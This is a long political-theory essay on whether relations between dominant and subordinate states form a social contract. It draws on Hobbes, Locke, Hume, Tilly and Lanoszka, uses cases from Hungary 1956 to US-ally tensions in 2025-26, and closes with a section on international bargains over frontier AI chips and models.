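Authority is harder to create, because it depends on acceptance. Lake's argument that the backing of the group obliges even those who reject a command fails if most of the people around them side with the opposition. A small faction can then give a foreign state bases, customs revenue and a canal route, but it can't give it authority over the rest of the population. It can only begin an arrangement that others may later come to accept. (Whether their acceptance would count as consent is a separate question.)

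One way to test this is to look at what happens when the faction's opponents take office. West Germany's Social Democrats had opposed the tie to the West but kept it once in office. In Georgia, the government that replaced Shevardnadze after the 2003 protests negotiated the closure of Russia's bases, and it left the Commonwealth of Independent States after the 2008 war. The Philippines hosted large American bases under the dictator Ferdinand Marcos. He fell in 1986, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty for the bases by 12 votes to 11.

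A bargain that survives a change of government has probably won wider acceptance, if the new government was free to end it. Moncada's Liberals kept to Nicaragua's arrangement with the United States after 1928, but thousands of marines were in the country when he took office.

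## Is it a contract if the weaker state had no real choice?

With so many marines in Nicaragua, Moncada was hardly free to reject the arrangement with Washington that he inherited. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether an agreement made under such pressure is binding. Lake models the exchange between dominant and subordinate states on the social contract of Hobbes and Locke, but Hobbes thought such agreements were binding and Locke thought they were not.

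### Promises made out of fear

Hobbes, in *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), defines a contract as a mutual transfer of rights. He thinks a promise made out of fear is as binding as any other where there is no government. A prisoner who promises a ransom in return for his life gets his life, so he owes the money. Hobbes applies the same rule to states. If a weaker prince accepts a bad peace because he fears a stronger one, he must keep it unless some new and just cause of fear arises. His original fear doesn't excuse him, since it didn't stop him from promising.

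In a later chapter, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, Hobbes extends this to government. People may choose a ruler because they fear one another, or submit to a conqueror because they fear him. They act out of fear in both cases, so if fear canceled promises, nobody would owe obedience to any government.

The conqueror's right to rule comes from the promise of the defeated, not from victory itself. A captive in chains has made no such promise, so he may justly escape and even kill his captor. He owes obedience only once the victor has trusted him with his physical freedom in return for his promise to obey.

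Hobbes is less useful to a theory of protection than he first appears. He thinks a prisoner who promises a ransom owes it because the captor has already done his part by sparing him. If neither side has performed yet and no higher power can enforce the agreement, Hobbes considers it void as soon as something new gives one side reasonable grounds to suspect the other. A protector's main promise, to fight in a future war, is still unperformed, so by this reasoning an alliance may bind less firmly than a surrender.

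Locke, in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), compares an unjust conqueror to a robber who breaks into a house and, with a dagger at the owner's throat, makes him sign over his estate. The robber gets no title to it, and neither would a king who did the same. Promises extorted by force "bind not at all", because the victim still has a right to what he lost, even if he handed it over himself. Locke clearly means this to cover states, since he says they are all in the state of nature with respect to one another.

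On Locke's account, even a conqueror with a just cause gains only power over those who fought unjustly against him and a claim to compensation for the damage. He has no right to govern anyone else, including the fighters' children. The descendants of the conquered may throw off his government until they freely accept one. They can do so only if their property is secure and they have either full liberty to choose their government or standing laws that they or their representatives have freely approved.

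West Germany came fairly close to meeting these conditions. Its elected parliament approved the agreements that ended the occupation in 1955 and took the country into NATO. But the occupation would have continued if parliament had refused, and Locke doesn't explain how free such a choice is.

Hobbes and Locke would judge the agreement that followed the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 very differently. Soviet troops seized Alexander Dubček, the leader of the Communist Party, and several colleagues, and flew them to Moscow. Almost all of the Czechoslovak leaders there signed a protocol accepting most of the Soviet demands, and the Soviets then let Dubček go home. Locke would hold that the signatures created no obligation. Hobbes would probably consider Dubček bound, because his position was much like that of a prisoner released on the promise of a ransom.

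International law has since moved closer to Locke's view. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if one side obtained it through a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. Some governments wanted the rule to cover economic and political pressure too, but the conference that adopted the convention only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A weak state that signs because a stronger one might shut it out of its markets is still bound.

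### The man on the ship

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), Hume argues that it is a mistake to look for a founding promise. Almost every government on record began with conquest or usurpation, and its subjects never thought their consent had created it.

Defenders of the contract may reply that people consent tacitly by staying. Hume answers that staying shows consent only if a person thinks he has a choice, and a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages can't really leave. One might as well claim that a man on a ship freely accepts the captain's rule "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he jumped.

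Hume also imagines a usurper whose garrisons are so well disciplined that nobody murmurs against him for a dozen years, though the people may hate him throughout. This is awkward for Lake, who infers acceptance from long-lasting ties and counts foreign troops as a sign of authority. A small country next to a great power is rather like the man on the ship, since it can't move away.

Hume says the truest tacit consent is that of a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Finland and Sweden were in a similar position when they joined NATO in 2023 and 2024. They had stayed out for decades, could see how the alliance worked, and applied after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They certainly feared Russia, but not the alliance they were joining. If fear of an outside threat made their choice unfree, few alliances would count as freely chosen.

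Hume's own explanation of political duty doesn't rely on consent. We obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, and we keep promises for the same reason, so basing obedience on a promise gives it no further support. Over time, people also come to regard a conqueror's descendants as their lawful rulers.

Lake could accept much of this, since he too thinks rule becomes rightful by providing an order that people value. But Hume's argument depends on rule being necessary, and that makes it much weaker for states than for individuals. Most countries in South Asia and southern Africa have survived without a dominant state, even if less peacefully than Western Europe.

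### When the strong state changes the alternatives

States can be pressured without military force. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Gruber argues that some states join international arrangements that leave them worse off than before because other states have "go-it-alone power". If the states that benefit from a new arrangement would still benefit without the others, they can create it without them. The others then can't return to the old situation and must choose between joining and being left out.

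Suppose a country gets 10 a year under the old trading rules. Its larger neighbors then form a bloc, and the country now gets 4 if it stays out or 7 if it joins. It joins voluntarily because 7 is better than 4, but it is still 3 worse off than it was under the old rules. Someone who saw only the signing would probably conclude that the country had gained.

Gruber's cases are European monetary union and NAFTA, the North American trade agreement of 1994. The United States and Canada already had a free trade agreement when Mexico asked for one in 1990. On his reading, Mexico had reason to fear losing trade and investment to Canada if it stayed out, so its request doesn't show that it preferred the new arrangement to the old one. In *Rethinking the Rational Foundations of Supranational Governance*, Gruber (1999) adds that supporters of such an arrangement have reason to make it hard for future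 opponents to undo. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, a review of Gruber's book, Rosecrance credits him with new insight into why states join but rejects his explanation of why international institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

A strong state can also threaten to end an arrangement it created. Herman (2026) reports in *North American free trade is gone, dead and buried* that in June President Trump said he was "not looking to renew" the agreement that replaced NAFTA, and repeated that the United States needed nothing from Canada or Mexico. If he was right, the United States had go-it-alone power in its purest form. Canada and Mexico had spent three decades building industries around access to the American market, so losing that access could hurt them more than never having had it.

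### When the protector causes the danger

The sociologist Charles Tilly thought that rulers often had more in common with gangsters than with parties to a contract. "Protection" can mean the shelter of a powerful friend or an insurance policy, or it can mean the payments a local strongman demands from merchants in return for not harming them. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) distinguishes the two by who controls the danger. A racketeer creates the danger and then sells protection from it. Someone who sells needed protection but has little control over the danger is a legitimate protector, especially if he charges no more than his competitors.

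In *Warmaking/Statemaking*, an earlier version of the essay, Tilly argues that governments often stimulate or even invent threats of foreign war. A government is running a racket, he says, to the extent that the threats it protects people from are imaginary or result from its own actions. Tilly was writing about European rulers and their own populations, and he argues that seeing those rulers as coercive, self-seeking entrepreneurs fits the past few centuries much better than the idea of a social contract does.

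Relations between states can fit the same description, as when Russia rescued Georgia's government while backing separatists there. The American role in Western Europe was much closer to legitimate protection, since the Soviet army would have been in East Germany whatever the United States did. But American bases and nuclear weapons gave the Soviet Union more reason to target the countries that hosted them.

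Tilly's test depends almost entirely on whether people submit to the person they fear or to someone who protects them from others, a distinction Hobbes thought irrelevant.

### Does the present exchange answer these objections?

Lake argues that authority depends on how the exchange works now, and doesn't require the weaker state to have freely agreed at the start. Even a relationship that began with an invasion can therefore become rightful later.

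If nearly every government began in violence, as Hume argues, and many still gained real authority, then his history doesn't show that violent origins rule authority out. The same point answers part of Locke's objection, because Locke accepts that later consent can put a bad beginning right.

It doesn't work against Gruber or Tilly, whose complaints concern the present exchange. Lake asks whether a subordinate does better by complying than by leaving, but the dominant state may decide how bad leaving will be. The table repeats the trade example and adds an invented case of protection. In the protection case, the country would lose 5 to danger if the protector didn't exist. The protector's behavior raises this loss to 12. Accepting protection reduces it to 2, but the country also gives up autonomy worth 4.

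| | Accepts the bargain | Refuses it | If the stronger state had not acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New trade bloc | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Protector that causes much of the danger | −6 | −12 | −5 |

In both cases, accepting is better than refusing, which satisfies Lake's condition for a stable exchange. But both weaker states would have been better off if the stronger state had done nothing. Lake's theory allows for this, since he accepts that a great power can threaten neighbors that stay out.

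Lake could answer that he is describing what people accept. Merchants may sincerely respect a gangster who keeps order in their street, and a population may sincerely accept a protector that causes most of its danger. That seems right, so authority in his sense can exist inside a racket. But then calling the arrangement a contract no longer implies that it benefits the weaker side. And if people accept the protector only because they don't know where the danger comes from, their acceptance would probably weaken when they find out. Researchers could look for this.

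Gruber's cases are less troubling than Tilly's. The United States and Canada were entitled to trade with each other on whatever terms they liked, and Mexico had no right to stop them. A racketeer, by contrast, has no right to create the danger he sells protection against. I therefore expect most people to say that Mexico made a real contract from a weak position, and to be much less sure about Georgia.

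### Can the weaker state leave?

Scholars often sort hierarchies by how much consent and how much coercion they contain. In *Beyond consent and coercion* (2013), Alexander Lanoszka argues that this is a conceptual mistake and proposes a different question. Dubček's signature seems to support Lanoszka's view, because it was an act of consent produced by coercion and is hard to place on such a scale.

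He borrows instead from republican political theory, in which a person is free only if nobody dominates them, meaning that nobody has unchecked power over them. A slave with a kind master may never suffer any interference, but remains unfree because the master could change his mind. Pettit's *The Globalized Republican Ideal* extends the idea from individuals to whole peoples, arguing that they should not be dominated by other states, international agencies or multinational corporations.

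Lanoszka sorts hierarchies by whether they involve domination. Where they do, the subordinate's freedom depends on the preferences of the dominant state, which can assert its supremacy whenever it likes. The subordinate also has no peaceful way to leave unilaterally. In a hierarchy without domination, the dominant state has something like a power of attorney. It may even coerce the subordinate, but only to advance the subordinate's interests.

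A researcher using this test checks whether the weaker state can leave peacefully and whether the dominant state can interfere with it arbitrarily. The researcher doesn't have to know what the weaker state's government was thinking when it signed.

### France, Hungary and Czechoslovakia

In March 1966, President Charles de Gaulle told Lyndon Johnson that France had decided to withdraw from NATO's integrated military command. He also wanted all foreign forces not under French control to leave the country by April 1967. The United States disputed France's right to end some of the base agreements on its own, but nobody threatened France with force. The United States removed its troops, and the alliance moved its military headquarters from near Paris to Belgium. France remained a party to the treaty, kept forces in West Germany by agreement, and rejoined the command in 2009.

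Hungary tried to leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in 1956. An uprising began in October, and on November 1 the new prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced Hungary's withdrawal and declared the country neutral. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later. About 2,500 Hungarians died in the fighting that autumn, and a new Soviet-backed government executed Nagy in 1958.

The Soviet leadership decided to invade on October 31, the day before Nagy announced that Hungary was leaving the Warsaw Pact. He made the announcement partly because more Soviet troops were already entering the country. The invasion was therefore not a punishment for leaving the pact, but it did stop Hungary from leaving. It also shows that Moscow could overrule a Hungarian government when it chose to, so Hungary fails both parts of the test.

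Czechoslovakia in 1968 is mainly a case of arbitrary interference. Dubček's government relaxed censorship and promised a more open form of socialism, but repeatedly said it would stay in the Warsaw Pact. Soviet, Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops invaded in August anyway. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, later argued that a threat to socialism in one country concerned all socialist countries. This argument gave Moscow a reason to intervene whenever it judged that such a threat existed.

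Three other subordinates took part in the invasion of Czechoslovakia, just as several Latin American states joined the United States in the Dominican Republic. If support from other subordinates makes a punishment legitimate, then the invasion of Czechoslovakia has a claim to legitimacy too, a result that Lanoszka's test avoids.

France fared much better than Hungary because the dominant state in each alliance responded differently. The written treaties don't explain the difference. The North Atlantic Treaty let members withdraw only after it had been in force for twenty years, in 1969 at the earliest, and the Warsaw Treaty also had an initial term of twenty years.

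### Where the test gives unclear results

The United States did not use force to keep France in the command, but the French case doesn't show that anything prevented it from doing so. This should worry a republican, because a master can let people go out of kindness and still have the power to keep them. To rule out domination, we would have to identify what checked American power. It might have been the institutions that Ikenberry describes, the reaction of the other allies, or France's own nuclear weapons. If it was the weapons, we can infer little from the case about smaller members.

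Albania stopped taking part in the Warsaw Pact in 1961 and formally left in September 1968, and the Soviet Union didn't invade. If we judge freedom by whether a state could leave, Albania looks freer than Hungary, although both belonged to the same alliance. The Soviet Union probably didn't invade because Yugoslavia and Greece separated Albania from the rest of the bloc. Being out of reach gave Albania a kind of freedom, but its exit isn't evidence that Moscow was exercising restraint.

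The two parts of the test can also give different results. In the same weeks as the Hungarian uprising, Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt after it nationalized the Suez Canal. The United States refused to support the pound, and held up Britain's access to money from the International Monetary Fund, until Britain agreed to withdraw. Britain could have left NATO peacefully, yet Washington forced it to abandon a war over an issue on which the alliance gave the US no authority. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, didn't think this was in Britain's interest, though an American official might have said it was.

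Someone has to decide what a subordinate state's interests are before a power of attorney can limit the dominant state. In 1968, a group of hard-line Czechoslovak Communists secretly asked Moscow to intervene, so the Soviet Union could claim to be helping the country's true representatives. The test of exit handles this case fairly well if it is applied to what happens when a government tries to leave. The test of arbitrary interference still requires deciding which faction speaks for the country.

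It is also unclear how much harm a state can face for leaving before it is no longer free to leave. In 1986 the United States suspended its defense commitment to New Zealand, which had barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from its ports. New Zealand was safe enough without the commitment to keep its policy. A country with a hostile army on its border might find the same peaceful response ruinous, which would make it about as free to leave as Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea.

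For this reason, Lanoszka's test handles Tilly's objection better than Gruber's. It identifies a racketeer who would attack anyone who stopped paying. It can miss a protector that provokes a third country and then lets its clients leave to face that country alone. It doesn't detect go-it-alone power at all, because a state can be free to leave an arrangement and still be unable to recover what it had before.

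### A social contract or a commercial one?

Even if the weaker state bargains freely, the result may not be a social contract. In *Four Conceptions of Authority in International Relations* (2021), Kustermans and Horemans argue that the deals Lake describes between pairs of states look more like commercial contracts. A social contract needs a community of the ruled, whose members agree to live under a common authority. Customers of the same electricity company each have a contract with it, but that doesn't make them a community of this kind.

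Kustermans and Horemans set three other conceptions beside the contractual one:

- Authority as domination is power that the strong have managed to make look rightful. (This is a different use of the word from Lanoszka's.)
- Authority as impression comes from the respect or awe that a ruler inspires in others.
- Authority as consecration comes from a connection to something that both ruler and ruled hold sacred.

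The objection matters because Lake himself bases authority on the backing of a group, and some American alliances are more like groups than others. NATO members promised to defend one another, so Norway has obligations to Portugal as well as to the United States. Japan and South Korea each have a defense treaty with the United States but none with each other, so they are much more like two customers of the same supplier than members of a group.

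Hobbes would have accepted separate deals. He thought that a conqueror could acquire a state as people submitted to him one after another, and that he would then have the same rights as a ruler chosen by an assembly. But those rights are absolute, so Hobbes's ruler can't forfeit his power and his subjects can't accuse him of wronging them. Lake's dominant state, by contrast, loses its authority if it stops supplying order. That condition is much closer to Locke, who would have insisted that the subordinate accept the bargain freely.

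## What happens when one side stops keeping the bargain?

According to Lake, a subordinate state that withholds a right it used to grant should get less protection. If the dominant state provides less order, or demands more in return for it, its subordinates should stop seeing its commands as rightful.

After a breach, we would also expect the four effects Lake reports for subordinates (lower defense spending, more open trade, help from the dominant state in crises, and joining its wars) to fade. The subordinate would rearm, look for other partners and stay out of the dominant state's wars, and the dominant state would be slower to defend it. Since hierarchy is a matter of degree, a partial breach might weaken the relationship without ending it.

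A small breach may have no visible effect. The weak state in the earlier invented example netted 3 from the bargain and would get 1 by looking after itself, so the dominant state could demand up to 2 more before the weak state would do better by leaving.

The weak state's response in the meantime depends on what it expects next. Suppose it can raise the value of going it alone from 1 to 1.8, by building its own weapons or finding other customers, at a cost of 0.3. If the dominant state demands 1 more and stops there, the weak state still gets 2 from the bargain, and the 0.3 is wasted. If the dominant state takes as much as it can, the weak state gets only the value of its alternative. That leaves it with 1 if it did nothing and 1.8 − 0.3 = 1.5 if it prepared. Such hedging makes most sense for a state that expects the demands to continue or fears that its protector will leave.

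### New Zealand's nuclear ban

New Zealand was an American ally under the ANZUS treaty of 1951, which also included Australia. Each of the three countries declared that an armed attack on any of them in the Pacific would endanger its own peace and safety, and that it would act to meet the danger. New Zealand kept its side of the bargain partly by following the US into the Vietnam War. Its government doubted that the war would succeed, but feared that the Americans would lose interest in protecting a country that stayed out. McGibbon (2009), in *New Zealand's Alliance with the United States*, puts the contingent at 543 people at its peak, about a thousandth of the American effort. Thirty-seven of those who served died.

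In July 1984, New Zealanders elected a Labour government under David Lange, which banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. Conventional warships were still welcome, but the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. Late that year, Washington asked to send the USS Buchanan, an old destroyer. New Zealand's chief defense adviser thought it reasonable to infer that the ship carried no nuclear weapons, but he couldn't guarantee it. The government asked for a different class of ship, Washington refused, and on February 4, 1985, New Zealand turned the Buchanan away.

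According to *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, a page on the government history site NZHistory, Washington cut its visible intelligence and military ties within days. In August 1986 it formally suspended its security obligations to New Zealand "pending adequate corrective measures", according to the official statement quoted in NZPA's *U.S. suspends treaty tie*. New Zealand's parliament made the ban law in 1987.

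The penalty was limited. The US ended favorable arrangements on training, equipment and intelligence, but didn't retaliate economically. The treaty remained in place, and Australia kept its defense ties with both countries. This left New Zealand safer than the suspension suggests. As McGibbon notes, any threat to New Zealand would also threaten Australia, which the US still promised to defend.

The two governments disagreed about which of them had broken the bargain. George Shultz, the US secretary of state, called port access an essential part of what New Zealand contributed. According to *Friendly Fire*, a history of the dispute, Lange held that accepting nuclear weapons had never been essential to the treaty. The treaty doesn't mention ship visits, so each side was claiming the right to decide a question that the text had left open. Shultz also said that New Zealand had the right to withdraw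 from the alliance by denying access, as one would say of a party leaving a contract. The phrase "adequate corrective measures" sounds more like a superior addressing a subordinate.

Public opinion doesn't settle the matter, although citizens grant authority in Lake's 2009 theory. Polls published in 1986 found that about 70% of New Zealanders opposed visits by nuclear ships and about the same share wanted to stay in ANZUS. When pollsters made them choose, 52% chose ANZUS.

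The political scientist Amy Catalinac interviewed 22 people involved in the dispute and analyzed parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984. She considered whether New Zealand was free riding, avoiding entrapment in American wars, balancing against American power or seeking autonomy. Her 2010 study, excerpted at length in Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*, concludes that it wanted autonomy. She suggests that allies want autonomy again when they feel less threatened. This fits the exchange of autonomy for protection, since a safe country gains less from protection for the same loss of autonomy. American pressure also backfired, because New Zealanders rallied behind a policy that only a bare majority had supported.

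Lake's four effects did not all fade:

| Effect | What happened after the suspension |
|---|---|
| Lower defense spending | New Zealand didn't rearm, and a later Labour government abolished the air force's combat wing |
| More open trade | The US imposed no penalty, but it gave Australia a free trade agreement in 2004 and New Zealand none |
| Help in a crisis | The US suspended its promise, and no attack on New Zealand tested what it would do |
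| Joining American wars | New Zealand sent a late, noncombatant contribution to the Gulf War and special forces to Afghanistan, and stayed out of the invasion of Iraq |

New Zealand had little to fear, which is probably why it didn't rearm. Its decision to send troops to Afghanistan fits Lake's argument less well. New Zealand had no American guarantee and sent them partly to improve its standing in Washington, so a country may follow the US into a war to win favor rather than because it is subordinate.

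Washington could do without New Zealand's ports, so it was probably more concerned about the example the ban set. Shultz complained that the ban would encourage people who hoped to tear at "the fabric of Western cooperation". Japan also had a policy against nuclear weapons in its ports, but it avoided pressing the Americans about what their ships carried.

### When the bargain stops paying at home

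New Zealand withheld a right while Washington still wanted the exchange. In *International Legitimacy Lost?*, Lake considers what happens when the dominant state's commitment weakens. He identifies one cause abroad and one at home.

The interests of the United States and its closest allies have been diverging for decades. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American protection was worth less to the Europeans, and their support was worth less to Washington. Under the repeated-exchange condition, a dominant state that gains less from its subordinates' compliance must give more weight to future benefits to keep its word.

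Lake stresses that an international order benefits some people within a country more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that American exporters and investors gain 6 from the bargain and workers in industries that compete with imports lose 4. The country gains 2 overall, but a government that depends on those workers will want to change the bargain, even if the allies have done nothing differently. The exporters and investors could pay the workers 5, leaving each group with a net gain of 1. But American programs to compensate workers for losses from trade have been small.

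Lake's claim that Donald Trump is a symptom of these changes, not their cause, has some support. In 2011, Robert Gates, Barack Obama's defense secretary, warned Europeans that American politicians might tire of paying to defend countries that spent so little on their own defense. But Obama's government didn't threaten to take an ally's territory, and a coalition that wants factory jobs back has no obvious need for Greenland. The two causes therefore leave a good deal unexplained.

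### Defense, tariffs and Greenland

Washington's demand on defense is closer to the old bargain than its other demands since 2025. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to raise their defense and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. A year later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth criticized the allies in Brussels and opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe (Scripps News, *Hegseth's Brussels broadside*, 2026).

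The US administration wanted the European allies and Canada to take over Europe's conventional defense, with the US providing backup, including with nuclear weapons, only if needed. Cook's *US defense review presses NATO allies* (2026) reported that about 80,000 American troops were still in Europe and that the size of the cuts would depend on how well the allies responded. The allies had feared losing as many as 25,000 troops. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that by mid-November the likely cut was about 5,000, because Washington looked favorably on the allies' higher spending. Europa Press' *EEUU ultima para el 1 de diciembre la revisión de su presencia* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to finish the review by December 1 and give priority to the Indo-Pacific.

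The demands on trade went much further. According to the Asian Century Institute, the average American tariff rose from about 2.4% when Trump returned to office in January 2025 to 17.9% that November. The administration argued in its trade agenda that persistent trade deficits were destroying American manufacturing (Skidelsky 2026, *What comes after America’s retreat?*).

Most allies gave way. Walt (2026), in *The Predatory Hegemon*, describes a one-sided trade deal that European Union leaders accepted in July 2025, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine. Japan and South Korea won lower tariffs by pledging to invest in the US. Trump imposed a 40% tariff on Brazil to get its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, pardoned, but Brazil refused. Washington lifted part of the tariff in November, after it had helped raise American food prices.

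Trump also wanted to annex Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, and threatened European states that opposed him with tariffs. The US already had extensive military rights there under a 1951 agreement, so he was seeking ownership of territory the US could already use. European governments sent troops to the island, in effect to deter the leader of their own alliance. The Lowy Institute's *Trump has swapped "productive hypocrisy" for crude exercises of power* reports that Denmark warned an American attack would trigger NATO's mutual-defense clause against the US itself. By September 2026, *Pentagon weighs withdrawing up to 40,000 US troops from Europe* (2026), from the small outlet YAC News, carried a headline saying that Washington had settled for military access it largely already had.

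### A new price for the same order?

One reading is that Washington still means to supply order but now asks more of its allies in return. Europe is rich enough to do more for its own defense, and China has made Asia more urgent for the US than it was in 1949. The order may also be worth the greater contribution. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) points out that the strongest states fought one another regularly before 1945 and have largely avoided it since, although nuclear weapons are part of the reason.

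The defense talks fit this reading fairly well. The allies agreed to pay more, and Washington apparently scaled back its planned troop cuts.

Lake thinks the new price is a mistake for the United States. In his view, Washington tolerates the allies' free riding in exchange for control over their foreign policies. Lake (2025), in *What Donald Trump Doesn’t Understand About Alliances*, calculates that if France nearly doubled its military spending as a share of GDP, to the American level, this would add only about $46 billion to the almost $842 billion that the United States spends. But the same increase across NATO's European members would come to roughly $300 billion a year, which is harder to dismiss.

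His stronger argument is that allies that can defend themselves have less reason to do as Washington says. In early 2025, Europe couldn't replace the American weapons going to Ukraine, so Trump could keep the Europeans out of his talks with Russia. If they rearm as he asks, he will lose some of that leverage. A consistent renegotiation would therefore reduce both American protection and American control.

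### Or extraction?

Walt thinks the relationship itself has changed. He calls the United States a predatory hegemon, meaning a dominant power that tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, even if both would gain more from some other arrangement. On this reading, Trump casts doubt on American protection to win economic concessions, not to make the allies better able to defend themselves. Walt points out that high tariffs make it harder for the allies to meet their defense spending targets. Using protection this way comes close to a protection racket, though Washington didn't create the Russian threat it offers to guard against.

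Trump has kept the promise of protection vague. Krugman recalls in *Decline and Fall of the American Empire* that Trump said his willingness to honor NATO's mutual-defense guarantee "depends on your definition".

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, described the old order much as Lake does. He said that American power had helped provide open sea lanes, stable finance and collective security, and that countries like Canada had gone along with rules they knew the strongest states would sometimes ignore. He also said that this bargain no longer worked. Few leaders of subordinate states describe the exchange so openly, and his account supports Lake's claim that it existed.

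Ronald Sanders, Antigua and Barbuda's ambassador to the United States, argues in *Has the Rule of Law Been Replaced by ‘Might is Right’?* (2025), a lecture to Caribbean lawyers, that the hierarchy among states hasn't changed, only become blunter. He says small states could always choose only within limits set by powerful ones. He also describes Caribbean governments guessing what a powerful partner expects and acting on it before being asked. Lake would see this as authority working well, but Sanders sees it as a loss of sovereignty.

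His own examples partly support the idea of an exchange, since the countries that most wanted protection were the most willing to go along with the US. From September 2025 the US attacked boats in and around the Caribbean that it said were carrying drugs, killing more than 80 people by the time he spoke. Trinidad and Tobago supported the American deployment because of its own problems with violent crime and trafficking. Guyana, much of whose territory Venezuela claims, welcomed it as a deterrent. Governments with less to fear mostly kept quiet or called for dialogue and respect for the law.

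### Telling the two apart

We need to say beforehand what each reading predicts, or we could choose whichever one fits the outcome. Goodhart (2021) complains that scholars tend to infer legitimacy from outcomes, so that when an order provokes a backlash, they conclude it had lost its legitimacy.

If Washington is renegotiating, its demands should concern the cost of the order and should stop for a while once an ally has met them. If it is extracting what it can, its demands should spread to unrelated matters, and each concession should lead to more demands. The demands on defense spending look like renegotiation, while the pressure over Greenland and Bolsonaro looks like extraction. Tariffs are harder to classify. A government might reasonably ask its allies to help pay for an order that eliminates some of its factory jobs, but Trump announced a further 10% tariff on Canadian goods after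 Ontario's government broadcast an advertisement criticizing his tariffs.

The allies' behavior suggests that they expect more demands. Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the US within a decade. The European Union signed new trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur. These steps take time and money, and would make little sense if the allies expected demands to rise once and then stabilize. Most of these allies also made concessions to Washington, presumably because they couldn't quickly replace its protection or its market. Some concessions may be smaller than they look, since Japan and South Korea spread their promised investments over many years.

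Rearmament is a poor test because Washington has asked for it. Where the allies buy their weapons is a better one, since American equipment ties them to American supplies and software. In *Hasty US exit from Europe could drive allies away from American arms*, Scanlon (2026) reports that a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that a hasty withdrawal could have this effect on important allies.

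European governments also refused to join the American campaign against Iran, as the Free Press notes. Lake's theory predicts such refusals after a breach, but France and Germany also refused to join the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when few doubted that the US would defend them.

The most useful evidence will come from how Washington treats allies that need it less. If it withdraws troops and accepts that Europeans will make more of their own policy toward Russia and China, each side will be giving the other less. If it withdraws troops but still punishes Europeans for acting independently, it will be demanding the same obedience for less protection, and Walt's description will fit better than Lake's.

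## What would states exchange in a bargain over advanced AI?

Washington has supplied order since 1945 mainly through troops, the dollar and access to its market. Frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time and the computing power needed to build them) could become part of that order, because few countries can develop it alone. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) thinks that by 2030 the largest training run (the computation that builds a model) could use 10,000 times as much computing power as the one for OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. It would require a data center that draws as much power as a city of a million people and an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

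O'Keefe (2024), a former OpenAI employee, points out in *Chips for Peace* that the leading developers and largest cloud providers are American, and so is Nvidia, whose chips are the standard for training large models. But a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 90% of advanced AI chips, and a Dutch one, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits. The US can defend a small ally without that ally's help, but it depends on other countries for its best AI chips. Some of the weaker parties to an AI bargain would therefore have things the leading state can't easily replace, which ought to get them better terms than Nicaragua had.

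### Goods and rights

The leading state could supply chips, access to models, a share of the money AI makes, defense against AI-enabled attacks, or early warning of dangers. It could offer any of these in an ordinary deal or in one that requires the other state to give up a right.

| What the leading state supplies | An ordinary deal | A deal that transfers a right |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The buyer pays and agrees not to resell them | The buyer also gives up Chinese suppliers, or lets the seller set its export policy |
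| Access to models | The buyer subscribes | The buyer gives up training frontier models of its own |
| A share of the gains | The recipient provides minerals, land or investment | The recipient adopts AI rules that the leading state writes |
| Defense against AI-enabled attack | The buyer pays for software and advice | The buyer admits inspectors to its data centers |
| Early warning | The two sides swap intelligence | The recipient keeps the secret and acts when told to |

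How much a state would lose by giving up these rights varies a lot. Most countries could give up frontier training and lose nothing, since they couldn't afford it anyway. Giving it up would be a real sacrifice for France, Canada or the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in early 2025 (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*).

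Nearly every sale comes with conditions, so conditions alone don't give the seller authority over the buyer. A car rental company can forbid customers to take its car abroad, but it can't decide which company they rent from next year. Similarly, a ban on reselling American chips concerns only the chips, but a demand that the buyer remove Chinese equipment from its phone networks concerns its other dealings, and so increases the number of its actions that another state regulates.

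Even then, the buyer may simply think the chips are worth it, without granting Washington any right to decide such questions in the future.

Ordinary purchases can still lead toward that position. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American chips and models offer a country a net gain of 4, while a Chinese supplier offers a net gain of 2. Washington can ask for rights worth up to 2 before the country prefers the Chinese offer. Once the country has built its data centers and software around American chips, switching might cost it 3. The Chinese offer is then worth −1, which is worse than having no supplier, so Washington can ask for rights worth up to 4.

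### What Washington asks of chip buyers

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. Eighteen close partners could have bought them almost freely, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and countries under American arms embargoes, including China, would have got none. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply, and began negotiating with buyers one at a time. That July, Trump also signed an executive order directing the Commerce Department to promote "full-stack" exports, which bundle chips, models, security measures and applications. A country that buys the whole bundle will find it harder to change suppliers.

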